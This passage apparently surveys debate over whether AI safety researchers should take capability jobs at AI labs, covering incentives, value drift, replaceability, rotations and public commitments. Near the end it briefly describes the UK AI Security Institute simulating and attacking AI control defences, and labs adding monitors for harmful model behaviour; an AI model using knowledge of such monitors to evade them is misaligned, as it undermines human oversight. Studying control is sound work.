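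Gao expects fewer promotions and less respect for doing the alignment research he considers important. He says he has never met resistance when publishing work that draws attention to extreme risks, although a former colleague replied that they had. Gao admits that he may have been lucky and that he is unusually willing to ignore incentives. His experience is good evidence that a determined person can stay in alignment research at OpenAI, but weak evidence of what the average researcher would do there.

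OpenAI's public position suggests a reason for this preference besides profit. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that safe AI requires real-world tests as well as laboratory experiments. Someone who believes this will value safety work that goes into a product. But a manager who cares only about the product would favour many of the same projects, so the company's choices can't show which motive is stronger.

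Such incentives can move a researcher towards capability work without a transfer. Someone choosing between two equally interesting alignment projects may pick the one that will also improve the next model, because it brings more computing power and a better chance of promotion. After several such choices, their skills and reputation will suit a capability team. Geoffrey Irving's unease at DeepMind shows that people can notice this tension while still doing the work.

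### Taking a capability job to learn

Some people take capability jobs planning to use the skills for safety later. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* asked 22 well-informed people with a range of views about this and received 11 answers. Anonymity let the respondents speak freely about employers and friends, but it also means readers can't check whether they were defending their own careers. The advice is a few years old, so it doesn't account for recent salaries.

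One adviser thought junior people would usually gain more in skills than they contributed to dangerous progress. This adviser was much less keen on jobs such as fundraising or generating excitement about a lab's results, which can advance capabilities a lot while teaching little that safety organisations need. The argument for learning on the job therefore holds only when the job teaches skills that safety work also uses, such as running large experiments.

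Another adviser warned about value drift, a gradual change in what a person cares about. A newcomer might make friends with capability researchers, start to admire the systems they build, and come to think AI risk is exaggerated without hearing a good argument. The adviser supported taking capability jobs to learn only if people kept friends who worried about AI risk and kept reading about it. For people who wanted to influence a lab from inside, the adviser recommended only very senior roles.

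The strongest objections were about time. One adviser imagined a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence (AGI) to study, or 10 years with it, in a world that would last only five years after AGI arrived. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, so they would need to have solved the other half before AGI arrived, which would take 10 years. Speeding up AGI would leave less time for that earlier work.

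Other advisers thought the categories were too broad. One worried most about work that makes large models cheaper to train, and reassured students that most student projects have little effect. Another expected important safety ideas to come from fields people now label as capabilities, and thought the commercial rewards for capability work were so large that a few extra people would barely matter.

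People who take capability jobs to learn skills, planning to return to safety work, may find it hard to leave. By the time they have the skills, they may also have better capability offers, a mortgage, a promotion and colleagues they like. One adviser warned about staying in a comfortable capability job and never getting around to safety. Without a count of how many people return, the advice is still informed opinion.

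### Would someone else have done the work?

If researchers' skills are interchangeable, one person's move might not matter, because someone else could fill either job. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Christiano making a version of this argument about RLHF. He says that as RLHF became more important, it also became more certain that others would have developed it. He expects safety research to account for only a small part of capability progress, since few people do it and they aren't trying to advance capabilities.

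The post replies that an obvious idea could go unused for a while because few machine-learning researchers worked at the cutting edge, and they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT. This argument is fair for the years before 2022 but weaker today, when several rich companies are searching for the same improvements.

A researcher can also be easier to replace in one job than in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senior alignment researcher joins a capability team that would otherwise have hired someone 95% as productive. The capability team gains only 5% of one person's output. The alignment team takes six months to find a successor who is 60% as productive, so in the first year it loses 70% of a person's output, far more than the capability team gains.

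The loss would be much smaller in applied alignment if, as Marks says, the lab could bring in a capable engineer from another team. It would be larger for someone who chooses research directions and supervises others, since safety organisations already lack such people. So the researchers capability teams can use most easily are not always the ones whose departure does the most damage. A senior person with strong engineering skills and good judgement about safety is valuable in both jobs, but hard to replace in the safety job.

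Two people with the same skills may also do a job differently. A comment in *agrippa's shortform* argues that if safety-minded people avoid the top labs, less careful people will replace them, and it credits safety-minded staff with setting up the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Marks doubts that this is a good reason to join now. He says many of Anthropic's capability staff already care about safety, so one more would add little influence, and he expects employees' influence to shrink quickly as AI does more of the research. He finds Anthropic's leaders responsive to good arguments, but warns that they might have deceived him.

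The effect of turning down a capability job also depends on how many people do it. If one candidate declines, the lab hires the next person on its list, but it may have to go much further down the list if every safety-minded candidate declines. Ngo therefore advises people to choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group. One commenter applied the same test but argued for staying, because if everyone who fears AI leaves, people who don't fear it will build it.

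Replaceability should apply to benefits as well as harms. A researcher who says that someone else would have caused the harm can't assume that nobody else would have made the safety improvements. One of Ngo's commenters compared this inconsistency to accounting fraud. If the researcher counted both the same way, the harm and the benefit might both be small, which would make the case for taking the job less exciting but more believable.

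### Proposed remedies

Rotation would give safety researchers production experience without making them leave safety for good. It would also make them easier to reassign, but a fixed end date and a guaranteed post to return to would reduce the risk that a three-month rotation becomes permanent. One of the anonymous advisers preferred that alignment researchers spend part of their careers in labs and part outside them. That would do more to expose them to different opinions, but they would lose access to the newest models each time they left.

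Researchers can also use the same skills outside the labs. Marks considers jobs at groups such as METR, Redwood Research and the US and UK government institutes much better for the world than speeding up a favourite AI company. One commenter thought most of Anthropic's technical staff would do more good at an outside evaluator.

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives an example of what such groups can do. When the UK AI Security Institute began its research on AI control, no developer had defences of this kind to test, so the institute's researchers simulated some and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors that check for harmful behaviour. This shows that outsiders can start useful work before companies need it, though it doesn't show that the institute caused the change. Outside groups can still lose people to capability work, as Epoch AI did when three of its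 staff founded Mechanize.

Ngo also wants individuals to publish the beliefs that would change their career decisions if proved false. He wants them to admit it later if events disprove those beliefs, or to say openly that their reasons have changed. He thinks that if Dario Amodei had publicly explained an intention not to advance capabilities, Anthropic's staff and supporters would have found it easier to respond when the company did advance them.

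Such statements would reduce the problem of hindsight, because readers could compare a researcher's reasons before and after a move. They would need to be specific enough to check. Marks has said he would change course if practical alignment research had made things worse, but nobody can directly check whether it has. Readers could much more easily judge a promise to leave a pretraining team by a given date, or to leave if the lab released a model without agreed tests. Confidentiality rules might prevent some employees from publishing even such a promise.

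Credit for declined offers would address Kulveit's complaint most directly, but refusals are hard to verify. One commenter observed that outsiders usually can't tell a researcher who turned down a lab from one who couldn't get in. A funder could ask to see the offer in confidence. Unpublished ideas are harder to verify. One suggestion was to post a cryptographic hash, a short code that can later prove that a text existed without revealing it now. Another commenter replied that proving an idea was good might take a lot of writing or even experiments, too much work for something the researcher intends to abandon.

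Researchers who stay away from the labs already gain some reputation for it, though unevenly. An organiser of private events said that in his circle, lab work counted heavily against people, especially work on capabilities. Others complained that former lab staff still got more attention than researchers who had stayed away. Kulveit would rather change the incentives than ask people to keep making sacrifices. Labs and funders would then have to offer secure funding and promotion for safety work that doesn't improve the product.
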